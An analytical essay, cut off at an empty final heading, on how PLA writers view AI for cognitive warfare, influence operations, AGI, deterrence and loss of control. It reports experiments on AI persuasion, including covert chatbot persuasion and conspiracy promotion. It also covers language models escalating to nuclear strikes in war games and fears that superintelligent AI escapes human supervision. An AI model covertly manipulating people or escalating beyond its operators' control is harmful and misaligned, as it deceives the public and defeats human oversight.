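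Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* in August 2026 that cognitive warfare, rather than traditional physical warfare, would be the core of advanced combat power, according to a Bloomberg report from that month that the Ukrainian site InternetUA published in translation. Zhu is senior but speaks only for himself here, and he also calls for breakthroughs in physical weapons, namely anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems. He wants AI to put the PLA ahead of its enemy in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. Only psychological warfare involves influencing anyone, while the other two are about improving the PLA's own thinking.

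Chinese writers often use "cognitive" broadly. Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists four parts of the concept: "reading the brain" (understanding how others think), "controlling the brain" (influencing them), "resembling the brain" (designing computers on its model), and "strengthening the brain" (improving one's own side's performance). The last group includes *认知域作战中听觉刺激智能化系统模型建构应用研究* (2026), which proposes a system that monitors soldiers' physical and mental state and adjusts the sounds they hear. Counting every Chinese article on the cognitive domain would therefore overestimate the interest in manipulating foreigners.

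Much of the interest that does exist comes from fear. The PLA's first duty is to keep the party in power, and the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 convinced its researchers that social media could bring down a government. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that they widely believe the United States is building, or already using, generative AI to undermine the party. Many of their articles describe what Americans might do to China. Such an article may be a warning, a disguised proposal for China to do the same, or both, and readers often can't tell which from the text alone.

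### Leaders, troops and publics

The theory has three targets, which call for different methods. With leaders and commanders, the aim is to make decisions worse or slower. Iida found that Chinese theory already treats the minds of national leaders and commanders as part of the battlefield. Zhang and Meng want algorithms to detect personal habits, which planners could use for traditional military deception aimed at a few people. For example, if a commander always reacts strongly to a threat on one flank, a planner who knows this can fake a threat there.

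Against troops, the aim is to weaken their will to fight, which can decide a war. In 2021 many Afghan army units surrendered with little or no fighting after the Taliban made deals with them and the United States withdrew its support. But those soldiers had good reasons to think their side was losing. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his troops to lay down their arms. He answered with a real video the same day, and the army fought on. The fake was crude, and a better one might have been believed for longer, but it also contradicted what Ukrainian soldiers could see around them.

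When Chinese writers discuss generative AI, the target they discuss most is the public. In Taiwan, the purpose would be to lower confidence in the government and the armed forces, and in the United States, to reduce support for coming to Taiwan's aid. PLA writers also discuss "public opinion decapitation" (舆论斩首), the destruction of a leader's reputation, which they regard as a tactic the United States used in the wars in Iraq and Libya. The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update* (2026) argues that Chinese espionage in Taiwan is meant to lower confidence in the government and the armed forces as well as to collect secrets, presumably because each spy prosecutors expose makes people wonder how many are left.

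### Four steps AI could improve

PLA writers expect AI to help with all four tasks in an influence campaign: learning about the audience, producing messages, delivering them and finding out whether they worked.

Chinese writers describe using profiles of individuals for "precision cognitive attacks" (精准认知攻击). Chen Changxiao and three co-authors argued in June 2023 that ChatGPT could analyze people's preferences, build personal "user portraits" and give each person material that suits their profile. They also thought it could help divide a society further by sorting people into small, closed groups that hear only their own opinions.

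They are interested in using AI to produce messages because the PLA is short of people who can write convincingly for foreigners. Chinese military researchers "routinely complain" about a lack of staff, according to a RAND paper quoted by The Washington Times (2023). Defense One (2023) reported that the same research suggests language models could also bridge the cultural gap. The PLA was still studying that gap in 2026, when military psychologists at the Air Force Medical University published *中西方文化差异视角下的认知域作战策略展望*, on what differences between Chinese and Western culture mean for cognitive operations. There is also some evidence of demand for tools. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found PLA requests for technology to generate and detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, voices or videos.

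Chinese writers see the largest change in how messages are distributed. Older social bots, which are accounts run by software, repeated fixed messages and were easy to spot. In April 2023 Zhou Zhongyuan, of a research institute that supplies command systems to the PLA, and two co-authors predicted that bots based on ChatGPT would have personalities, answer other users and keep up long conversations. PLA writers also discuss how a chatbot that people already use could "subtly influence" them over months or years. They mostly raise this as a danger from Western models, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga found none who called on China to build such a model on purpose. He adds that China's censorship rules will tilt its public models toward the party's views anyway.

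Feedback gets less attention and may be the hardest step. Software can count views and replies in real time, but those counts don't show whether anyone's beliefs changed, and people who change their minds about a war may never post about it. If the system learns from those counts, it will get better at attracting attention but not at persuading people.

### Li Bicheng's system

Li Bicheng's work is the best-documented Chinese attempt to join these steps together. He spent his career at PLA research institutions before becoming a professor at the civilian Huaqiao University, and he has continued to write with PLA researchers and receive PLA funding. *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying*, an October 2024 RAND study of Li by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, uses Chinese-language sources to trace how the PLA came to embrace foreign social media. It dates the early experiments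 to 2017 and 2018 and the full embrace to 2019 onward.

By 2016 Li was designing a system for "online public opinion struggle" that would create and spread false content. In 2019 he wrote an article with a researcher from Base 311, the only PLA unit known to specialize in influence operations. They complained that existing posts were mechanical, took no account of personality, occupation or age, and so were easy to identify and delete. Three years before ChatGPT's release, Li proposed a system in which AI would both write and deliver the posts. In 2020 he and three co-authors published a model for simulating how online opinion responds to such "guidance", which would let operators test a campaign before running it.

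Li's papers show that someone close to the PLA had a detailed plan and understood the main weakness of Chinese propaganda, but not that the PLA built the system. The Washington Times (2024), reporting on the RAND study, wrote that Li was "leading the Chinese military into adopting AI" for this work. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a co-author of the study, had been more careful. He testified in February 2024 that there was no direct evidence that the PLA had adopted generative AI for influence operations, but that it could if it chose to.

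He also said it might hesitate because a language model may produce something that the party forbids. An officer could end his career if his software told foreigners that COVID-19 came from China. Making the model politically safe would probably make it worse at the job. Getting data is another obstacle, since PLA researchers complain that their own organizations don't share it.

### What Chinese campaigns have achieved

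The public record shows many Chinese campaigns and little proven effect. In 2023 Meta exposed a large Chinese network of fake accounts. *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino, 2023) reports that more than half a million Facebook users followed at least one of them. But the network had used click farms in Vietnam and Brazil to raise its numbers, people rather than AI still seemed to be running it, and the real-world results were marginal. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, Taiwanese officials accused China's Ministry of State Security of making videos against President Tsai Ing-wen with AI voices and fake presenters. The videos apparently attracted little attention. A set of YouTube channels that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute exposed in December 2023 drew an unusually large audience with AI-narrated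 video essays.

Cases from 2025 and 2026 show wider use of AI. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts behind several operations that probably came from China, including one that wrote comments for TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. Its investigators generally did not see such operations get more engagement because of AI. That August, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. This is close to what PLA writers mean by user portraits, but having a politician's profile does not mean being able to change that politician's mind. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Takaichi Sanae, who became Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT had refused.

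None of these cases is firm evidence about the PLA, because several party and state bodies run such campaigns and outsiders can seldom tell which one is responsible. The PLA may also be better at hiding its campaigns than the others are. Still, as Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes, Beijing's continued spending doesn't prove the campaigns work. Officials may be paying for them because they think Xi wants them.

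### What experiments on persuasion found

The evidence is clearer on the narrower question of whether AI can change minds at all. Experiments show that it can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The typical conversation took 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and AI by about 13. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity.

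The AI's advantage came from quantity. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A bot that pretends to be a Taiwanese student on a messaging app would have to work under similar limits, or its speed would reveal that it was a bot. Still, matching some of the world's best debaters would greatly help a military that cannot find enough staff, especially if it could run thousands of such conversations at once.

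Other findings support the Chinese expectations about production. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Instructing a model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to mislead, but a state that runs its own model can leave that instruction out. A later correction undid the damage, which could help the defending side if it can reach the same people.

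The evidence for profiling is weaker. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) compared a single generic message with messages tailored to the reader and with AI conversations. All of them changed attitudes, but tailoring and conversation added little. This is evidence against the promise of "precision cognitive attacks", at least on ordinary political questions. Facts seem to matter more. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, found that an AI persuaded much less well when it could not use evidence. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference.

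*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against the idea of slow, hidden influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

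A one-point shift could still matter across a whole country, but it would not have changed the result of Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. About 14 million people voted, and the winner led by about 915,000 votes. If every voter had used such a chatbot and one in a hundred had switched from the winner to the runner-up, the lead would have shrunk by about 280,000 votes, or less than a third. This estimate assumes that a shift on one policy carries over fully into votes, which it rarely does, and that everyone in Taiwan uses a chatbot that China controls. However, the experiment covered a single policy for only two months, and a chatbot that someone relies on for years might have more effect.

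An attacker could not easily get the 21 points either, because the target has to sit through the argument. People in experiments do so because a researcher assigned them to, but a Taiwanese voter can close the window. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs outside the laboratory that AI was moving opinion as these studies would predict, and found none. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence. Warnings may also help defenders. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short notice about AI's persuasive power made people harder to sway on political questions.

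All of these experiments dealt with peacetime opinions. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot can persuade soldiers to surrender or a population under missile attack to give up. Frightened people with poor information may believe things they would normally check, but they may also rally behind their government and distrust anything that could come from the enemy.

### Is general AI needed for this?

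Current language models are good enough for most of this work. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission in 2024 that the PLA "will not need the best models" and that even the original ChatGPT would more than meet its basic needs. Chinese models passed that standard long ago. If they have not yet given China much influence abroad, the limits of the models are probably not the main reason.

Some Chinese writers expect AGI to have an unusual power over language and belief. A more capable model might find better arguments, and Chen and colleagues found that some models persuade better than others. But the experiments suggest that such a model would still need a willing audience and a source that the audience trusts. On social media, where posts are short, it would also lose the advantage of volume that let AI beat the debaters.

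The case for something closer to general AI is stronger when the target is an enemy headquarters. To deceive a commander, a planner has to coordinate false radio traffic, real troop movements, decoys and leaks to support the same false conclusion, then revise the plan as the enemy reacts. This requires understanding the whole campaign and how a particular staff reasons, and a specialized system would have very little data to learn this from. Allied planners did it before the Normandy landings in 1944, when they convinced German commanders that the main attack would come at Calais. An AI that could plan a similar deception within hours would be far more valuable to the PLA than even a very large number of bots.

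## Do Chinese military writers expect general AI to be decisive?

A few Chinese military writers expect general AI to change war profoundly, but many PLA writers who think AI will transform war never mention general AI. The fullest case for its importance is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an essay by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University, printed in *PLA Daily* on January 21, 2025. It argues that AGI will disrupt war far more than mechanization or informatization did, but even this essay doesn't claim that the first country to build AGI will win. In November 2026, three other writers in the same newspaper instead put the turning point at the moment when a military uses so many intelligent systems that it has to reorganize around them.

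### The battlefield singularity

Years before Rong and Hu wrote about AGI, some PLA thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human thought, and Kania named her 2017 report after this "battlefield singularity". Futurists use "singularity" for the point when AI improves itself faster than people can follow, so the military term can sound more closely related to AGI than it is.

The military version of the singularity requires only speed. If a ship's radar picks up a missile 30 kilometers away traveling at 300 meters per second, the crew has 100 seconds, enough time for an officer to check the contact and give an order. At 1,500 meters per second, the crew has 20 seconds and needs a defense that already has permission to fire. Navies have had automatic guns for this purpose since about 1980. A military can therefore pass the singularity one task at a time with specialized software, and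 may have passed it in missile defense while its generals still have weeks to plan a landing.

Some PLA writers saw dangers in this. In *PLA Daily* in May 2020, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma: both sides would be safer if they held back, but neither dares to, so each fields systems before they are reliable. They imagined a fully automated battlefield where, as soon as war began, AI would pick out targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and plan strikes. The other side would have so little time to respond that the temptation to strike first would grow. Xu and Yang also warned that human oversight might weaken or disappear, from tactics to strategy, and that cheap unmanned forces would make it easier to start a war.

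Xu and Yang made these arguments without mentioning AGI. Almost five years later, Rong and Hu made several of the same arguments, but with AGI as the cause.

### Who wrote the AGI essay, and for whom do they speak?

Rong and Hu both belong to the College of Joint Operations at the National Defense University. The university trains the PLA's most senior commanders and answers directly to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the armed forces. Hu is a professor who held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order for one of Hu's military honors. By 2020, users of the PLA's education platform had played Hu's audio course on the science of war more than 33 million times.

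These details come from an annotated English translation posted on LessWrong. The translator argues that when someone like Hu writes about AGI in *PLA Daily*, "it is not futurism", and that it would be wrong to assume nobody at the top in China thinks strategically about AGI. Hu's career does show that someone the PLA trusts to teach its officers took AGI seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of what the leadership thinks. Many professors teach future commanders, and nothing suggests that the honor Xi gave Hu was related to Hu's views on AGI.

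The essay's placement in the newspaper also doesn't show that the PLA has adopted its view. It ran on page 7, in the Military Forum section, under a standing slogan of Xi's about studying war, as part of a column on intelligentized warfare that had run more than 70 installments by April 2023. A signed article there shows only that a view is permissible. An editor would be unlikely to announce a policy in this form, since all five of the essay's headings are questions and the introduction invites the reader to explore them with the authors.

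Almost all the authorities Rong and Hu name are foreign. They cite the historians Geoffrey Blainey and Yuval Noah Harari, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Plato, and an American experiment with language models. They don't mention any Chinese AGI program or policy document. Their paper looks more like an introduction to a foreign debate for Chinese officers than a guide to what the PLA plans to build.

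### More than an enabling tool

Rong and Hu reject the view, which they say many people hold, that large language models are only an "enabling" technology (赋能) that makes existing weapons smarter but can't cause a military revolution. People who hold this view point to cyberwarfare, which many countries once expected to transform war and which now seems somewhat overrated. Rong and Hu answer that "AGI's disruptive nature is entirely different", because it would react much faster than humans, know far more and speed up scientific progress.

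Part of their evidence doesn't support expecting AGI to be different. They list current military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, intelligence analysis, training and logistics, and say "enabling" is too weak a word for them. But these are mostly jobs for specialized AI, so the list is a reason to take today's systems seriously.

It is also unclear what Rong and Hu mean by AGI. Their introduction describes it as human-level intelligence. The translator notes that the essay gives the Chinese term 通用人工智能 once and then switches to the English letters "AGI", and takes this as a sign that they mean a transformative technology rather than merely general-purpose AI. That reading fits the passages on machines that surpass humans. But Rong and Hu also call large language models "a representative form of AGI", and by that standard AGI existed when they wrote. Some of their claims are thus predictions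 about a future machine, while others describe products already on sale.

The argument about science is the essay's strongest reason to think general AI could be decisive, though Rong and Hu give it only one sentence. A better ship-recognition program improves only ship recognition, while a machine that does research well could improve radar, batteries, missile fuel and codebreaking at the same time, and then help design its own successor. No specialized system offers a comparable advantage. AI has also become much more useful in research since January 2025.

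How much a military would gain from faster research depends on how well it can test, manufacture and field the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new radar takes eight years to invent and design, and another six to test, manufacture and introduce to units. If AGI does the first part ten times faster, the total falls from 14 years to 6.8. That would be a large advantage if it applied in many fields, but the PLA would still need factories, trials and trained crews. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms"), a *PLA Daily* article from October 2026, similarly argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command as well as technology. Someone who believes this even of nuclear weapons is unlikely to expect AGI to win a war by itself.

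In a July 2026 *PLA Daily* interview about China's progress in AI, Zhang Shuangxi, of the Academy of Military Science, described AI's role in science more modestly. He called it an "intelligent assistant" that shortens research and makes experiments cheaper, with examples from new materials, medicine and mathematics. He presented this as a benefit to society and did not connect it with weapons. He also said that China was weak in basic theory, original algorithms and some high-end chips, all of which a country would need to reach AGI first.

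In November 2026 the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, was still using "enabling" (赋能), the word Rong and Hu objected to. Its article *浅析AI赋能机理*, roughly "A brief analysis of how AI enables", treats the study of enabling as the key to military advantage.

### Attack and the temptation to strike first

Rong and Hu consider Blainey's theory that wars happen because countries misjudge each other's strength or will. If AGI made such judgments more accurate, there might be fewer wars. They accept that AGI could prevent many mistakes, but they don't expect it to end war. They argue that some wars have other causes, and that an opaque machine nobody has used in combat would create a new "artificial intelligence fog". A leader with very precise predictions might also become overconfident and gamble.

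They then argue that AGI favors the attacker, because autonomous weapons would become so fast and numerous that they would be hard to defend against. Striking first would then be the best defense, which would raise the risk of war.

Suppose a country's losses in a war are *F* if it strikes first and *S* if the enemy does, and the probability that the enemy will attack is *p*. The country's expected losses are *p* × *S* if it waits and *F* if it attacks, so attacking looks better once *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. With invented losses of 60 for *F* and 80 for *S*, attacking looks better only if the enemy is more than 75% likely to attack. If AGI makes surprise attacks more effective, so that the losses become 30 and 100, the threshold falls to 30%. A government that thinks an attack is 40% likely would wait in the first case and strike in the second. The enemy can do the same calculation, which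 gives each side another reason to fear the other.

The argument holds if AGI favors attack, but Rong and Hu offer little evidence that it would. Defenders can also use AI, to spot an attack earlier or to keep their forces moving. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong concluded in 2020 that AI strengthens conventional deterrence between great powers and does not upset nuclear stability. They expected AI to spread forces out into looser networks that are harder to destroy. In the calculation above, such forces raise *F* and lower *S*, which makes waiting safer. But Jia and Wang were writing about neural networks as tools that process data according to explicit rules, and their conclusion might not hold for an AGI that learned to find submarines, for example.

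Other Chinese academics also fear first strikes but blame the United States for the risk. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, of two universities in Shanghai, argued in 2025 that Washington is letting AI spread from conventional to nuclear weapons, which could provoke a preemptive nuclear strike and an arms race. They want international rules and cooperation with the United States, but they also want China to greatly strengthen its own intelligentized forces. Chinese warnings about instability can therefore also be arguments for more weapons, which broadly fits Xu and Yang's prisoner's dilemma.

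Rong and Hu also fear that AGI will spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that countries will field it before it is ready. Easy spread is hard to reconcile with a decisive advantage, because no country stays ahead for long if many can get AGI cheaply. Building a leading model takes huge data centers, but copying a finished one is much cheaper, so the first country to build AGI might have a real but short lead. The essay gives no estimate of how long that lead would last, although the argument for striking first depends heavily on it.

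### AGI as a deterrent

Rong and Hu ask whether AGI could become an "ultimate deterrent", meaning a power so great that nobody can use it, like nuclear weapons under mutually assured destruction. They doubt it, mainly because of a dilemma over who gives the order to fire. If humans keep that authority, AGI loses much of its power to deter, and if they hand it over, machines decide who lives and who dies.

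Rong and Hu support the second half of the dilemma with an experiment in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks in a war game, even from a neutral position. The experiment comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which all five models tended to escalate and some used nuclear weapons. Rong and Hu attribute it to Cornell University, but the translator notes that the researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and a wargaming group at the Hoover Institution. Cornell only hosts the server where the paper first appeared. News reports made the same mistake, so Rong and Hu may have relied on the press. The tested models are long out of date, and their behavior in a game doesn't show how a military would use a language model.

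The first half of the dilemma, that human control weakens deterrence, holds only where a response has to come within seconds. Nuclear powers already deter each other with people in charge, because some of their submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate hours later.

Rong and Hu's other objection, that nobody can accurately assess an enemy's AGI, is more serious. Satellites can count missile silos, and instruments can detect a nuclear test. But a country that shows what its AGI can do, for instance by breaking into a network, also shows the enemy what to repair. If it shows nothing, the enemy may not believe the threat or may exaggerate it, which Rong and Hu think is likely. Exaggeration could make the enemy more cautious, but it could also persuade the enemy to strike before the AGI it imagines is ready.

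Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao, two Shanghai scholars, argued in 2024 that AI will make nuclear deterrence less effective because it spreads easily and is hard to trace. Their point about tracing is sound, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify. Neither their argument nor Xu and Yang's first-strike argument depends on general AI.

### Losing control

Rong and Hu go further on control than the other PLA writers discussed here, asking whether people could still supervise an AGI that surpassed them. They report that Hinton has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and that some researchers doubt humans could supervise superintelligent AI. Rong and Hu themselves say only that the question deserves deep thought.

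They also describe a less direct way to lose control. Following Harari, they argue that language holds civilization together, so a machine that masters language could overturn a society without becoming conscious. It would not need killer robots, because it could persuade people to pull the trigger. Humans might even worship it as a "deity". In this passage the danger sometimes comes from AGI itself and sometimes from malicious people who use it. A military could use ordinary counterintelligence against such people, but this would be little help against its own AI.

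Later PLA writing on loss of control is more practical. In August 2026 Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao published an article in *PLA Daily* on "military agents" (军事智能体), their term for software and machines that can recognize targets, assess a situation and plan actions without direct human control. They put loss of control first among the risks. The more autonomous an agent is, they write, the harder it is to predict, and one misjudgment could set off a catastrophic chain reaction. They propose several layers of safety valves, emergency procedures and ethical red lines. They also say stopping work on agents for fear of accidents would be even worse than ignoring the risks. In their view, loss of control is a problem for engineers and commanders to manage, and it can happen with a machine much less intelligent than a person.

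### Why Rong and Hu keep humans in charge

Despite these warnings, Rong and Hu see surprisingly many limits to what AGI will be able to do. They argue that war is at its core about "human nature" (人性), which comes from culture, history, behavior and values, and which AI can hardly reproduce. In their view, AI might analyze the classics of military theory and even offer original views about them, but it could never grasp the practical side of war. They conclude that humans must keep control and that AI must stay "aligned" with human values.

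This conflicts with the definition of AGI in the essay's introduction. If a machine matches humans across most mental tasks, the essay needs to explain why practical judgment should be an exception. A lack of combat experience can't be the whole explanation, since many human officers have never fought a war either. Rong and Hu also argue that humans must control AI because someone could misuse it in a moment of passion. The translator rightly finds this logic strange, since passion is a weakness of the humans who would be in control.

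*PLA Daily* had already printed a call for human control three weeks earlier, on New Year's Eve. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reported that the article called AI a tool without self-awareness, which should guide human decisions but not replace them. Rong and Hu reached the same conclusion from a much more dramatic premise.

### What they recommend, and the editor's reply

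Rong and Hu advise the PLA to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously. They say it should study AGI to avoid falling behind, strengthen oversight, learn to work with it, and above all guard against an enemy's "AGI surprise strike". The translator notes that "surprise strike" (突袭) refers to a sudden attack, not an unexpected technical breakthrough. Rong and Hu do not call for a crash program, a budget or a target date. Their emphasis on surprise suggests that they feared another country's AGI at least as much as they hoped for a Chinese one.

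A November 2026 article in the same newspaper, by Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei, gives a reason to doubt that one surprise would decide a war. They make the familiar case for learning faster than the enemy during a war, and add that weapons and command systems are approaching physical limits on speed. In their example, a fighter aircraft meets a new enemy tactic and shares what it learned through a combat cloud, and aircraft fighting elsewhere receive a countermeasure within minutes. A new tactic would then work only briefly and in one place. They also think a quick victory between opponents of similar strength would be very difficult. All this assumes that the defender's network survives the first attack, and an AGI attack might be designed to destroy that network.

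The afterword by the editor, Ye Chaoyang, makes the essay less urgent. Ye cites Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Ye writes that people repeatedly think they have covered 90% of the distance from weak to strong AI, and from specialized to general AI (通用人工智能), and then find that they have covered barely 10%. Ye also writes of the "enabling applications" of intelligent technology, returning to the idea that Rong and Hu had tried to get away from. Ye still thinks that whoever sees the trend clearly will be better placed to take the initiative, but this is advice to pay attention over a long period, which a reader could follow without expecting AGI soon.

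### Three stages without AGI

Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng's article in *PLA Daily* on November 12, 2026, is about as ambitious as the AGI essay but never mentions AGI. It describes how a whole fighting force might become intelligent in three stages, each of which creates a problem that leads to the next stage.

| Stage | What changes | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling (赋能增效) | AI improves separate tasks, while the force keeps its old structure | The old structure limits how much the whole force can gain |
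| Restructuring (体系重构) | Command becomes flatter, units from several domains combine, and machines get partial autonomy | The force needs more than the new structure can deliver |
| Autonomous evolution (自主演进) | The force senses, decides, coordinates and improves itself | People have to balance autonomy against control |

During the enabling stage, the PLA would collect data, test systems and build trust between people and machines. For example, software that predicts spare-parts demand makes a supply unit work better but doesn't change the unit's place in the army. Restructuring begins when AI use passes a critical scale and becomes necessary. If thousands of drones can share targets directly, for instance, a headquarters that passes every report up and down the chain only slows them down.

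This critical point is the most important difference from Rong and Hu, who expect war to change when AI becomes intelligent enough. Sheng and colleagues expect it to change when the military uses enough AI, which the PLA could in principle achieve with a large number of specialized systems.

Sheng and colleagues don't describe the technology in enough detail to settle whether the last stage would need general AI, and they give no dates. A network can adapt without understanding anything, as the internet does when it sends data around a broken cable. Zhang and Meng, writing in *PLA Daily* in the same month, imagined something similar for intelligence work. Soldiers, drones and command posts would each interpret part of the battlefield, and this "wise group" would replace the "central brain" and keep working after the enemy destroyed a headquarters. But inventing a tactic against a weapon nobody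 has seen before is much harder than rerouting messages. A force that could invent such tactics reliably, without human help, might have something close to general AI, whatever its designers called it.

The writers are also ambiguous about the role of people. At first a person approves each step, then only supervises and intervenes, and eventually may be "out of the loop" (人在环外). Yet the writers insist that autonomous evolution does not simply mean removing people, and they want humans to design the rules and remain the final judges. Someone outside the loop can't judge each strike as it happens, so these positions are consistent only if people set the limits beforehand and step in when something goes wrong.

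Their warnings about loss of control resemble those of Xu and Yang. They say that AI is fairly easy to obtain and spreads in many ways, and that highly autonomous offensive weapons could make wars more likely to start, increase misjudgments and damage strategic stability. They propose international rules and final human control as remedies, but don't discuss a machine that surpasses its operators.

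### How often PLA writers name general AI

The clearest signs of interest in AI at or above the human level would be the terms 通用人工智能 (general or general-purpose AI), 强人工智能 ("strong AI") and 超级智能 ("superintelligence"). None of them appears in five *PLA Daily* articles on AI and intelligentized warfare from July to November 2026: the interview with Zhang Shuangxi, the articles by Kong, Yuan, Sheng and their co-authors, and Zhang Xicheng's essay on the race to intelligentize. The January 2025 essay uses 通用人工智能 when introducing the subject and again in Ye's afterword, where its meaning is ambiguous. Ye mentions strong AI once, as a later stage of development, and superintelligent AI comes up once, in the remark about researchers who doubt that humans could supervise it.

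Five articles are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if they were a random sample, which they are not, finding no such term in any of them would be compatible at the 95% level with a true rate as high as 45%. It is more telling that these writers had obvious occasions to use the terms. Kong and colleagues wrote about autonomous agents that escape control, and Sheng and colleagues about a force that improves itself, yet neither group needed a word for general AI. The translator of Rong and Hu, who followed PLA writing more widely, also found no visible follow-up to their essay and reported that PLA discussion in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

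A writer can also describe a race without meaning a race to AGI. Zhang Xicheng compares preparing for intelligentized war to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first, and says a side half a beat slow may never catch up. The fields he wants the PLA to lead in are unmanned attack and defense, intelligent sensing and quantum information. He warns against chasing individual breakthroughs, because even an advanced device is only a "technology ornament" (科技摆件) if its data don't connect with other systems and nobody knows how to use it. By this standard, the PLA could win the race with better integration and training, even if another country had the most capable model.

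### Why did RAND find so little about uncontrolled AI?

The RAND review by Wang and colleagues covered January 2024 to July 2025, which includes the date of Rong and Hu's essay, yet it found little Chinese military writing on uncontrolled AI. That finding could still be right, since one essay among more than 100 texts is less than 1%.

The choice of texts probably explains part of the result, since many were technical papers. An engineer writing about classifying ships has no reason to ask whether a superintelligence would obey orders, a question that belongs in essays on military theory.

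PLA writers often worry about a weapon that misjudges its target or starts an escalation, but rarely about a machine too intelligent for anyone to supervise. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, read roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023, and found that the writers acknowledged both loss of human control and unintended escalation as risks. A review that counted those warnings would find a steady concern about uncontrolled AI, but it might find only a single essay if it looked just for superintelligence.

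Timing may have mattered too. Takagi's articles appeared before RAND's period began, and those by Kong and Sheng and their colleagues appeared more than a year after it ended. PLA writers may have paid less attention to loss of control in between, or the review may have missed what they wrote. Searching *PLA Daily* from those 19 months for 失控, "loss of control", would help decide between these explanations. Searching for AGI would not help, because most PLA writers who warn about losing control don't use the term.

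## What do Chinese writers think AI cannot do for a commander?

Most PLA writers want AI to search, calculate and propose, and want a human commander to decide what matters and take responsibility for the result. Some of the technical weaknesses in AI that they described a few years ago have eased. But the PLA still has almost no recent combat data, and by its own account some of its officers are bad at the judgements this would leave to them.

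### Who judges and who calculates

Zhang and Meng, whose November 2026 article supplied the slogan that people judge quality and machines measure quantity, describe the commander and the software as one thinking unit. In their scheme, many such units share the analysis, and the commander picks a plan that is good enough. Suppose the software gives a night landing a 60% chance of success with 400 casualties, and a dawn landing a 70% chance with 900. The software can calculate these figures, but whether the extra ten percentage points justify 500 more casualties depends on the purpose of the landing, and Zhang and Meng leave that judgment to the commander.

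Zhang and Meng also want a database of past wars, exercises and peacetime operations that commanders could consult through a large model. The art of command would then depend less on individual genius and more on knowledge the army has accumulated. The model's output might contradict a commander's hunch or include a plan the commander had never considered. They conclude that the advantage will go to the side with the more advanced and adaptable system, not the more experienced one. That conclusion is convenient for China's army, which last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Their proposal also gives the machine some of the creative thinking they reserve for people, since it could come up with new plans.

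A *PLA Daily* article from December 3, 2026 gives humans four tasks: understanding complex situations, seeing the essence of a war, making value judgements and bearing final responsibility. Progress in AI could make part of this list outdated, since AI may learn to understand complex situations. But even a more capable AI could not bear final responsibility, because a court can punish an officer but not a program.

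Ideology also shapes what these writers can say. In *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Chinese naval personnel, Zhang Long (2024) rejects both contempt for AI and belief in its omnipotence. Zhang Long argues that AI can change the form of war but not its essence, and that soldiers and common people still decide who wins. Mao wrote in 1938 that people, not weapons, are decisive, and a PLA author could hardly contradict him. Yet in the same passage Zhang Long predicts weapon systems with a weak center or none, which will "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model".

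### In, on and out of the loop

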